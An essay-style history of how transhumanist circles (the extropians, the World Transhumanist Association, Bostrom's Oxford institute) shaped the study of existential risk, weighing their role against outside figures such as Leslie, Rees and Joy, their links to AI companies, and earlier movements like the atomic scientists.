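# Whether organised transhumanist movements help or hinder the spread of concern about existential risk

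## What transhumanism and existential risk are, and how they came to be linked

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond the present limits of human lifespan, intellect and body. An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Human extinction is the clearest example. The two ideas are logically separate, and many people fear extinction without wanting to live for a thousand years. They are linked historically because Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who defined existential risk, had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and tried out the idea on transhumanist audiences before publishing it. Concern about existential risk has since reached governments, churches and the general public. People who share that concern disagree about whether its origins in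 an organised transhumanist movement still help it or now hinder it.

### The two definitions

Max More, a British-born philosopher who led the movement's early Californian branch, wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism in 1990. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats it, applying the word to philosophies that seek to carry intelligent life "beyond its currently human form" through science and technology. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), which close to a hundred people helped to write, gives a longer definition. It describes transhumanism as a movement that considers it possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally, above all by ending ageing and enlarging people's mental and physical capacities. The definition also includes the study of the promise and dangers of the technologies needed to do this, which makes concern about catastrophe part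 of transhumanism rather than an objection to it.

In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, a critical history, Alexander Thomas (2024) thinks such wording flatters the movement. In his view, anyone who studied the technologies and found that the dangers outweighed the benefits would have abandoned transhumanism.

The standard definition of existential risk comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which defines it as a risk where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom also sorted risks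 by probability, which he meant subjectively. The first atomic test therefore counted as an existential risk because some people at the time feared it would ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not have.

Bostrom put such risks in their own category because the usual ways of managing risk don't work for them. People can't learn by trial and error from a disaster that nobody survives. Existing institutions developed in response to wars, epidemics and accidents that humanity survived. Safety from extinction is also a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so markets will tend to supply too little.

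The word "potential" makes the definition cover much more than extinction. If everyone survived but technology permanently stopped advancing, that would count as an existential disaster, and three of Bostrom's four classes of such disasters refer to a "posthuman" condition. This bears on Thomas's complaint. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, which suggests that he did not have blind faith in progress. But he did not conclude that people should give up the dangerous technologies, because giving them up permanently would itself be an existential disaster by his definition.

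### From a magazine to a research field

Most of the early dates below come from *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), written by an insider, and from the *Timeline of transhumanism* on the wiki Timelines. Many of the later dates come from *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a short history of research on existential risk.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Max More and Tom Morrow publish the first issue of *Extropy* magazine |
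| 1992 | They found the Extropy Institute, which runs conferences and the extropians mailing list until it closes in 2006 |
| 1998 | Nick Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+ |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes his paper on existential risks |
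| 2004 | Transhumanists set up a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies |
| 2005 | Bostrom establishes the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closes in 2024 |
| 2006 | Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson start the blog Overcoming Bias |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky's discussion site LessWrong opens; Toby Ord co-founds Giving What We Can, an early effective altruist group |
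| 2012–2016 | New centres open: in 2012 Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in 2014 the Future of Life Institute, in 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI |

The Singularity Institute must have been founded before 2005, the year Beard and Torres give, because Bostrom's 2002 paper cites a 2001 document by Yudkowsky on the institute's website. The error matters a little because it reverses the order of events. Yudkowsky was already writing about how to make a superhuman AI friendly when Bostrom drew up his list of existential risks, and Bostrom referred readers to that work for a fuller analysis of badly programmed superintelligence.

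The paper's early history shows how closely transhumanism and existential risk were linked. In April 2001 Bostrom, then at Yale, presented an early version in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the institute in 1986 to prepare the world for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of materials and machines atom by atom. In *Existential Risks*, a message to the extropians list on 12 May, Bostrom (2001) announced a "presentable version" and included a spoiler warning for anyone planning to hear him present it again in Berlin at Transvision, the transhumanists' conference. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a separate note to Foresight's readers, he wondered whether it might grow into a white paper for the institute. The paper came out the following year in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which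 transhumanists had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

Bostrom's acknowledgements are more mixed. He thanked Hanson, a regular on the extropians list, and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, but also John Leslie, a philosopher outside the movement who had published a book on human extinction in 1996. He had also discussed the subject with the ethicist Peter Singer and with Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had called in *Wired* for limits on research into the most dangerous technologies. His ranking of threats, though, seems to reflect conversations with Foresight's members. He listed the sudden catastrophes roughly from most to least likely, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second.

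Beard and Torres argue that technology enthusiasts became so interested in the end of the world because the same tools could do both good and harm. Gene editing that might halt ageing might also help someone build a pathogen, and a machine intelligent enough to solve humanity's problems might destroy humanity. People who spent the late 1990s thinking hard about the benefits of these technologies, and who assumed they would reach their full power, discovered the harms in the process.

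### Associations, a network and their successors

Arguments about "the transhumanists" often fail to distinguish between membership organisations, a looser group of people who talked on the same mailing lists, and later communities that never called themselves transhumanist. A conclusion about one may not apply to the others.

In the FAQ, Bostrom describes the World Transhumanist Association as a democratic, non-profit membership organisation that held conferences, issued press statements, coordinated student chapters and sought academic acceptance for transhumanism. He and Pearce also hoped to shed the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. Transhumanists, he wrote, recognise a moral duty to promote efforts to reduce existential risk. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) lists reducing existential risks among the priorities that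 deserve heavy funding, at least in the wording that Humanity+ adopted in 2009. It also defends life extension, reproductive choice and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, so anyone who signed up out of concern for human survival was endorsing those causes too.

In a later declaration, printed in IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?*, French and German transhumanist associations were among those who pledged to "join with movements working to reduce existential risks" and to educate those movements about threats they did not yet take seriously. By then, the associations evidently saw that others were doing much of this work.

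People could join the extropians list without signing anything. Bostrom remembers the Extropy Institute's list and conferences as a hangout for, among others, people who liked futuristic ideas but were "not necessarily joiners". He names Hanson, Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko and Hal Finney among the more thoughtful regulars, and admits that the quality of the postings varied. This network's membership overlapped too much with the associations' to credit the network with all the good ideas and blame the associations for the embarrassments. Sandberg founded the Swedish Transhumanist Association in 1996, according to Timelines, and he and Chislenko both helped to write the Declaration. Yudkowsky helped to edit the entire FAQ.

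Three successor communities took over people and ideas from transhumanist circles, but not the name. Rationalists gathered around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to study how to reason well. Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways to do the most good. AI safety researchers work on keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Beard and Torres stress that effective altruism has no built-in commitment to transhumanist values, although the vast majority of the earlier existential risk researchers embraced it.

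Thomas draws the boundary much more widely and counts as transhumanist anyone who advocates radical technological enhancement, whether or not they belong to the movement. He does this because the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey both refuse the label, and even Bostrom has grown ambivalent about it. His definition is sensible for a study of ideas but works badly for judging an organised movement. The natural comparison group is people who held similar ideas but avoided the name, and his definition counts them as transhumanists too.

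### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide the academic study of existential risk into three waves. Both have worked in the field, and Torres is also one of the best-known critics of transhumanism and longtermism, so they write as participants and in places argue a position.

On their account, the transhumanist wave begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper. It drew on total utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they add to the universe, including that of extra people. It also drew on the transhumanist hope that enhanced beings might enjoy goods nobody can yet imagine. Researchers sorted risks by cause, such as an asteroid, an engineered virus or a hostile machine, and looked for a point at which to interrupt each chain of events.

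A longtermist wave followed as effective altruism grew after 2009. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists compare actions by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They prefer the action with the highest total. In 2015 Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt accordingly redefined an existential risk as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Effective altruists also funded both existing and new institutes.

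Researchers in the systems-based wave focus less on the initial shock and more on the weaknesses that turn it into a catastrophe. A Cambridge group led by Shahar Avin proposed in 2018 that any catastrophe scenario needs a critical system (such as the food supply) that fails, a mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and a breakdown in human efforts to stop it. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complained that the field had favoured "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over slow and messy ones such as the loss of topsoil. Researchers in this wave differ in their ethical views, and some reject the aim of maximising future value.

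Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not cohesive social groups. Many scholars have moved between them without noticing much change in their views, and the later waves have not replaced the earlier ones. Bostrom started the first wave, supplied arguments to the longtermists, and appears again alongside the systems thinkers with a classification of civilisation's vulnerabilities. The waves therefore can't be treated as rival movements and compared for success. The sequence does show that people can now research existential risk, with posts and colleagues, without holding any of the founders' transhumanist premises.

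### What it means for a concern to spread

Bostrom wanted concern about existential risk to spread. His 2002 recommendations begin by calling for more research and public awareness, so that a political debate about countermeasures could start. Whether this has happened depends on the measure used.

Reach is the number of people who encounter the concern, acceptance is the number who take it seriously, and fidelity is how accurately they pass it on. These can move in opposite directions. A film about killer robots has enormous reach but may reduce fidelity through what Bostrom called the good-story bias, people's tendency to find dramatic scenarios plausible because they have seen them on a screen and to dismiss dull ones in which everybody simply dies. The meaning has drifted even among specialists. Beard and Torres find that many researchers now speak only of extinction or collapse, and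 that the philosopher Adrian Currie uses "existential risk" for a threat to the existence of almost anything. A minister who applies the phrase to any large disaster increases reach, and perhaps acceptance, but reduces fidelity.

Which audience becomes concerned matters as much as how that concern is measured. Scientists do the research and lend it credibility, officials make rules, donors provide money, and the public votes and complains. A name that attracts a donor may put off an official. Beard and Torres, writing about the years up to 2020, say they watched the subject go from "crazy and outlandish" to mainstream attention in about five years. They were well placed to notice this change, but their account is an impression and does not show which audience changed its mind or why.

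### Three claims

People who argue over the movement's influence make claims of three kinds, and each needs its own evidence.

Some say the transhumanist movement helped start concern about existential risk. Testing this claim means asking what would have happened without the movement. Leslie's book preceded Bostrom's paper by six years, and the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003 without the backing of any transhumanist association.

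Others say the link damages the concern now. Beard and Torres come close to this when they write that most people are likely to find the field absurd if told that the aim is to explore the posthuman realm and create astronomical numbers of future people. They offer no survey to support this, so for now it is a forecast. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp propose a partial remedy, which is to study catastrophic risk separately from the question of what makes extinction good or bad.

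The remaining claim is that building a community of this sort is a good strategy for gaining influence. Bostrom makes an early version of this argument in his FAQ. He argues that humanity's whole future may depend on how people manage the coming technologies, and that because very few people are working on this, one more can make a significant difference. He concludes that joining the transhumanist project may be the most efficient way to improve the world. His premises support working on the problem, but they do not settle whether to do so in a transhumanist movement, a university department or a pressure group with a single demand.

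Transhumanists can have helped concern about existential risk get started even if their association with it does damage now, because the audiences and the alternative messengers are different. In 2001 Bostrom needed people who would listen to a talk on self-replicating machines and comment on it, and few outside transhumanist circles were offering to. Advocates now have to persuade ministers and laboratory scientists, who could hear the same warning from somebody with no connection to cryonics. The association raised acceptance from almost nothing among the early listeners, but it may well lower acceptance among the later ones.

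This history is weaker evidence for the strategic claim than its supporters might hope. Even if the movement did start the concern, that is a single success, and anyone who copied the method today would be addressing the later audience.

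## The argument that a transhumanist community made existential risk a subject of study

The case for crediting transhumanists starts from the fact that no university had a home for the general study of threats to human survival before about 2005. Transhumanist mailing lists and societies brought together people who thought radical technologies were feasible and therefore saw their dangers early. Some of these people took the subject into institutions and found donors for it. On this argument, the study of existential risk would have started later or been weaker without them.

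Most of this argument is history that readers can check against the record. Its conclusion is a guess about what would have happened without the movement, which is much harder to test.

### Before the subject had a department

Scholars had studied ways the world could end for decades, but mostly one at a time. Specialists had worked on nuclear war since the 1940s, starting with the atomic scientists. Beard and Torres describe how the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks out sunlight and crops fail. They also mention the philosopher John Somerville, who founded a society of philosophers against "nuclear omnicide" in 1983. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom called the literature on preventing nuclear war vast and said he had nothing to add to it.

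Nobody, though, had the job of comparing these dangers or looking for new ones outside the existing disciplines. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about how dung flies live than about existential risks. He blamed the neglect partly on people's dislike of a depressing topic, partly on the newness of the technologies, and partly on the subject's speculative, interdisciplinary character, which is a handicap in a university.

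Sandberg (2024) explains the handicap in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious disciplinary home, and Bostrom's institute began with none of these. Sandberg worked there from 2006 until it closed, so he has some reason to stress how unlikely its success was, but his details are convincing. In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

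Isaac Asimov, a biochemistry professor better known for his science fiction, published *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979. Beard and Torres consider it the first non-fiction book on possible existential catastrophes. Asimov could write a general survey without a department devoted to the subject, but it was hard to get a job studying it.

### What the lists and societies contributed

People have reason to worry about self-replicating nanobots only if they think such machines are possible. Many people on the extropians list took them seriously and argued about what would happen once they existed. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) claims that the best of these online conversations were in some ways far ahead of anything in printed books or journals. He was praising his own circle, but the later careers of regulars such as Hanson and Sandberg suggest that his praise wasn't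 just loyalty. Yudkowsky started a narrower list, SL4, whose members talked mainly about superhuman AI. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how startling a futuristic idea is.

But believing in a technology doesn't make people afraid of it. More's principles for the extropians included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", and none mentioned catastrophe. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Ough (2025) writes that Yudkowsky's excitement about the possibilities of AI had turned to terror by the time he worked with Bostrom.

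Warnings about several of the dangers also predated the list. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Drexler discussed the strategic problems of nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, two years before the first issue of *Extropy*. The network seems to have collected more warnings than it originated. Collecting them was still useful, because a general theory of existential risk needed someone to consider the problems of nanotechnology and AI together.

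Ordinary members' views are harder to determine. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, describes surveys of World Transhumanist Association members in 2004 and 2005, which drew more than 1,100 replies. One aim was to find ten statements so widely accepted that people could use them to test whether they were transhumanists.

In the association's third survey, released in January 2008, almost a third of respondents expected emerging technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", according to *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008). Reynolds, a critic of the movement, was surprised that so many members seemed happy to promote technologies from which they expected such results. Defenders of the movement could use the same figure to argue that the association is a likely place to find people willing to prepare for such an upheaval.

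The figure is weak evidence for either side. Some respondents may have taken "cataclysmic" to mean not a disaster but the singularity, a sudden transformation brought about by machines smarter than people, which many transhumanists looked forward to. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* discusses a survey in which 58% of radical leftists and 45% of everybody else supported singularitarianism, whose adherents think the singularity would be good and want to help bring it about. The association's survey also came six years after Bostrom's paper, so some members may have got their concern from him.

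The order of events also weakens the evidence from the Transhumanist Declaration. In 2009, Humanity+ adopted the wording that calls for heavy spending on existential risks. Baily and colleagues, including Bostrom, had drafted the original. The clause shows that the organised movement endorsed the concern, but not that the concern began there.

Transhumanists also helped by creating the journal that published Bostrom's 2002 paper, a long classification of ways humanity could end. But Bostrom could get strange ideas into mainstream journals too. In 2003 *Philosophical Quarterly* published his argument that people might be living in a computer simulation. The transhumanist journal was convenient, but there is no sign that it was his only option.

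### A stage that people leave

In 2009, Kaj Sotala, a Finnish transhumanist who later spent several years on AI strategy research, described a cycle that he thought many members went through. A newcomer first discovers life extension and superintelligent AI, gets excited, subscribes to the mailing lists, joins a local chapter and tries to tell everybody. This phase typically lasts several years and involves hundreds of hours of reading.

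The member then becomes disillusioned, still agreeing with the philosophy but realising that discussing a technology doesn't bring it any closer. The same people keep having the same arguments, such as whether a computer upload of a person would be only a copy. The member may also wonder why people who want to use new technology need a special name, when people who use mobile phones don't have one.

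In the last phase, reorientation, some people give up transhumanism altogether. Others keep its goals but train in a relevant field, do research or try to reach a wider public. Both groups drift away from the lists. Sotala didn't think newcomers should skip the early enthusiasm, since it gave them motivation for later work.

If he was right, the societies recruited people who then moved on, and membership size is a poor measure of their influence, because a society could look stagnant while its former members did important work elsewhere. Sotala's own career fits part of this pattern. He moved from the lists into research on AI strategy, found that he neither enjoyed it nor felt good at it, and stopped. Much later he wrote that he no longer had a strong transhumanist identity and that AI now seemed to him more likely to lead to dystopia than to utopia.

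His account is one member's generalisation, and nobody seems to have counted how many excited newcomers went on to work on existential risk. The well-known successes are easy to name, but people who read the lists for a few years and then lost interest have left little trace. If a dozen of several thousand members became important researchers, the community might have been very valuable for recruitment, or those dozen might have found the subject anyway.

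### How the subject reached Oxford

In Ough's account, the Future of Humanity Institute came about through a few personal connections. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist, had produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research at Oxford on the future. Bostrom, by then a postdoctoral fellow at the university, took his case to its development office.

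According to institute lore, Bostrom then talked to Martin over dinner about existential risk and transhumanism, and Martin was "blown away". Ough calls this a second-hand anecdote. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom says there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's institute.

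Sandberg gives figures for the main grants and gifts, which show how modest the founding money was compared with what came later.

| Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through the Oxford school he funded | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| The same school's programme on future technology | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
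| Private individuals | £760,000 | Before 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism | £1.6 million | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 |

Martin already thought of the twenty-first century as a "make or break century" and was looking for people to fund, so it would be too strong to say that transhumanists converted him. The pitch came from an Oxford philosopher, after a tip from another philosopher, and not from a transhumanist association. But Bostrom had something to propose because he had spent years working out his ideas among transhumanists, and he recruited from the same circle. Sandberg, a fellow extropian, came for an interview in July 2005 and started the following January. Drexler, whom Ough also counts as an extropian, was another early hire. Toby Ord, by contrast, came through an interest in how best to help the world's poor.

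Human enhancement was easier to fund than research on extinction. The institute's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford researchers concentrated on cognitive enhancement. Sandberg says the staff tried to meet the grant's requirements while protecting time for the questions that really interested them. The most obviously transhumanist part of their programme thus helped to pay for research on extinction. By 2010 they were winding down the enhancement work because they expected it to matter much less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes.

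They also built an audience. In November 2006 the institute helped to start Overcoming Bias, a group blog from which LessWrong later grew. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published a collection of essays on the subject. Yudkowsky, who had no academic position, spoke at the conference. Hughes (2008) reported in IEET's newsletter, *EMERGENCE*, that he and his colleague Mike Treder had spoken there too. Leading figures from the organised movement were now speaking at an academic conference on a subject that their own societies had discussed for years.

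So members of the network did bring the subject into a university. It is less clear how much credit the associations deserve. They had given Bostrom listeners, colleagues and somewhere to publish, but the subject became paid research through Martin's money and Oxford's reputation.

### Leslie, Rees and Joy

It is harder to say whether someone else would have made existential risk a subject of study. At least three candidates could have done so without a transhumanist association.

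John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) contains what Beard and Torres call the most detailed defence of the doomsday argument. Leslie asks readers to think of themselves as a random sample of all the humans who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 100 trillion. A random person's chance of being among the first 100 billion is about one in two in the first case and one in a thousand in the second. Finding oneself among them is therefore 500 times more likely if the total is small, so on this argument, whatever odds a person gave the shorter future beforehand increase by a factor of 500.

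Most outsiders are sceptical of this reasoning, but it matters to the history because Bostrom adopted and developed it. Beard and Torres also find in Leslie's book the method that Bostrom later used, which was to identify dangers by their causes and look for ways to prevent each one. Academic philosophy therefore offered many of the ideas needed to study existential risk, but Leslie didn't build an institute around them or recruit a team.

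Martin Rees was Astronomer Royal and one of the best-known scientists in Britain when he published *Our Final Century* in 2003. In it, he put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. Beard and Torres think this estimate has little scientific value, but they credit the book with drawing public and scholarly attention to existential risk.

Yet even with Rees's fame and the success of his book, his own university, Cambridge, didn't get its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk until 2012, nine years after the book was published. Rees was one of the founders, but according to Sandberg, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, was instrumental in setting it up and became its first executive director. This is probably the best evidence that the subject would have developed more slowly without Bostrom's group. It isn't conclusive, because Rees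 might have moved sooner if Oxford hadn't already had an institute doing the work.

Bill Joy's case is awkward for both sides. The warning he published in *Wired* in 2000 owed a great deal to transhumanist thinking. He described how talking with Ray Kurzweil and reading Kurzweil's forthcoming book had made him uneasy, and he drew on Drexler for the dangers of nanotechnology. He therefore didn't discover the problem entirely independently. A defender of the movement can fairly argue that Joy would have had less reason for alarm if nobody had been willing to describe these technologies in detail.

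But Joy was able to get the ideas from a conversation and from books without joining anything, and Drexler's book was older than the Extropy Institute. He then published the warning in a popular magazine and drew the opposite moral from it. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", and he hoped for a society based on altruism instead of a technological utopia. His example suggests that the concern depended more on transhumanist writers than on transhumanist organisations.

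Joy's example also shows that without Bostrom's circle, the subject might have turned out different, not just "later or weaker". If people who agreed with Joy had founded the field, they might have worked on which research to forbid and how to enforce the ban. By Bostrom's definition, a permanent ban of the kind Joy wanted could itself be an existential disaster. Whether a field founded on Joy's views would have been weaker depends on whether such bans can work, and Joy and Bostrom disagreed about that.

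Research on the rights of artificial beings offers a rough comparison, because it developed without a single community behind it. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) traces it to about a dozen streams of work, including animal ethics, law and science fiction, with transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism together making up just one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the "civil rights of robots" in 1964 and thought the problem might arrive much faster than people expected, but detailed discussion remained rare for decades. In a 1985 article, the philosopher William Lycan argued that artificial humans could have the same moral rights as people. Harris found only one later publication on any topic, a work about abortion, in which another author cited the article.

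Harris also found that researchers on AI rights often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests. Work on existential risk might have stayed similarly scattered, with Leslie, Joy and Rees each attracting readers but nobody connecting them. The two cases differ, however, because nuclear weapons had already made human extinction a serious political subject, while robots with feelings remained hypothetical. Academic interest in AI rights also eventually grew very quickly. The comparison therefore makes it more plausible that the network helped the study of existential risk develop some years sooner, but gives little reason to think the field would never have grown without it.

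### The same network and the AI race

The network may deserve credit for starting the study of existential risk early, but it may also have increased the risk from advanced AI. People in the same circle helped start the companies now racing to build it.

DeepMind is the clearest example. Demis Hassabis founded it in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. The conference was the Singularity Summit. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, places the meeting at a party at Thiel's home, where Hassabis caught his attention by talking about chess. The party may have been part of the same event. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind.

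Hassabis later called Thiel DeepMind's first "major" investor, according to Pulse Nigeria. Pulse Nigeria calculated that if Google bought DeepMind for the reported $600 million, Thiel's fund would have received about $164 million, more than a quarter of the price.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind but played a much smaller part. In reply to the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company.

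In January 2011 Hassabis gave a talk at the Future of Humanity Institute's first conference on AI, where Bostrom's colleagues circulated an early manuscript of his book *Superintelligence*. When the book came out in 2014, Elon Musk praised it publicly, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Both men helped to found OpenAI in 2015. Their praise shows that the book's warning was reaching people who were about to build the technology, though it doesn't prove that the book led to OpenAI.

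Some of the safety research was also useful to the people building AI. Ough notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after periods at the institute, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and developers use those judgements to train it to give answers people prefer. Every major language model now depends on this method, which makes models better behaved and presumably easier to sell.

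Concern about superintelligence and competition to build it spread together because Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not persuade people that it was dangerous without first persuading them that it was possible and would be enormously powerful. An ambitious engineer may remember the promise of power best. Someone who accepts the whole warning may still decide that it would be safer to build the machine before a more careless rival does.

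One could reply that the companies would have appeared anyway. Bostrom argued in 2002 that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it. He thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones, which he called differential technological development.

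He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, but that getting it early would be desirable because it could help with other risks. For instance, it could advise on policy and shorten the period between the invention of dangerous nanobots and the arrival of defences against them. Because at least one founder of the field had given a reason for wanting the technology soon, it is harder to describe the AI race as an accident that befell people who had only ever wanted to prevent it.

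The claim that the companies were inevitable is also a problem for the movement's defenders. If somebody else would have funded DeepMind, perhaps somebody else would have started the study of existential risk. A defender can answer that investors can make money from AI, while nobody in particular profits from safety from extinction, because it benefits everyone. A little support should then make more difference to the neglected research than to the industry.

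That answer is reasonable for the 2020s, when investors were competing to put money into AI, but less convincing for 2010. Hassabis told *The New York Times* that he spent a year preparing for his meeting with Thiel, which he is unlikely to have done if willing investors had been easy to find. The network may have given scarce help to both sides at about the same time.

Defenders can also argue that it was better for the people building AI to have heard the warnings than not. Hassabis had known the people worried about AI since DeepMind's earliest days. The argument would be stronger if anyone could show what he or the other founders did differently as a result.

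Narrowing the claim to the formal associations does not help either. Neither the Extropy Institute nor the World Transhumanist Association founded DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Anyone who credits the wider network with the Oxford institute also has to count the network's part in the AI companies.

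## What happened to earlier movements of scientists and intellectuals

Nobody can test whether people would have begun to study existential risk over the past thirty years without the transhumanists. The next best evidence comes from other small groups that tried to change what governments and professions took seriously. Two of them, the atomic scientists and the followers of Alfred Korzybski, feared that civilisation would destroy itself. The founders of bioethics and neoliberalism had other aims, but they gained so much authority that people who want to build up research on AI risk have studied their methods.

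How these groups fared depended partly on whether their members belonged to the relevant profession, whether anyone already had authority over the subject, whether their funders stood to gain from their success, and whether the organisation outlived its founders.

### The atomic scientists

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, members of Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill. It would have given control of atomic energy to a commission of military officers and civilians, and imposed long prison sentences on scientists who broke its secrecy rules. Physicists who had just built the bomb organised to stop the bill, Garisto writes in *APS News*, the American Physical Society's newspaper. Their slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!" They thought other countries would soon work out how to make a bomb and that nothing could stop one from getting through, so only international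 control could keep people safe.

The army had accidentally made it easy for the physicists to organise by gathering them into a few large laboratories, where they got to know one another and learned to dislike military supervision. By the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. The following August he signed a different bill, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

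This was a small movement. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the lobby that the physicists founded, had nearly 2,500 members in 1948, according to FAS's *Our History*. But roughly ninety percent of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, supported its mission, according to the encyclopedia article *Federation of American Scientists*, so its representatives could claim to speak for the people who knew most about the subject. *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, by the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz for the National WWII Museum, describes a Senate committee that spent most of November and December 1945 learning about atomic energy with the scientists' help. It also lists allies with no expertise but many members, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions.

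The scientists won most of what they wanted on the running of American atomic research, although they had to accept a military liaison committee. They failed to win the demand that mattered most for human survival, international control, which the Cold War soon made virtually impossible. Their knowledge of physics gave them much more authority over laboratories and secrets than over relations with the Soviet Union.

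Scientists in Chicago also started a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Beard and Bronson (2023) explain in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that the Federation lobbied politicians while the *Bulletin* tried to educate the public, because its founders believed politicians would act responsibly only under public pressure. Bronson was running the *Bulletin* when she co-wrote this, so it is partly the magazine's own account of its history. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the bomb, drew a clock for the cover with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the editor moved the hands to three minutes to midnight, which made the clock something newspapers could report on whenever it changed.

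The Doomsday Clock has reached a huge audience and is still in use long after its creators' deaths. In January 2026 the board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set it to 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). Its fidelity is more doubtful, because one number now covers nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI, and nobody could check whether 85 seconds is more accurate than 100.

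### A manifesto for people who disagreed

By 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a warning that communists and anti-communists could both sign. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) and nine other scientists promised to avoid wording that favoured either side. They asked readers to set aside their politics and think of themselves as members of a species whose disappearance none of them could want. The signatories added footnotes where they disagreed. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be "agreed by all and in the interests of all", while the American geneticist Hermann Muller wanted all reductions in armaments to be balanced.

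The Transhumanist Declaration ties the prevention of extinction to cryonics and life extension. Russell's method was almost the opposite, and it was a better way to recruit people who agreed about one danger and little else.

This neutrality took a lot of effort. The signatories had called for a conference of scientists, but it took two years to convene, partly because a politically balanced group was hard to find, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. Twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a retreat. Eaton paid for the meeting and wanted later ones to include people from outside science, but the scientists wanted to keep the conferences to themselves because governments listened to them as scientists.

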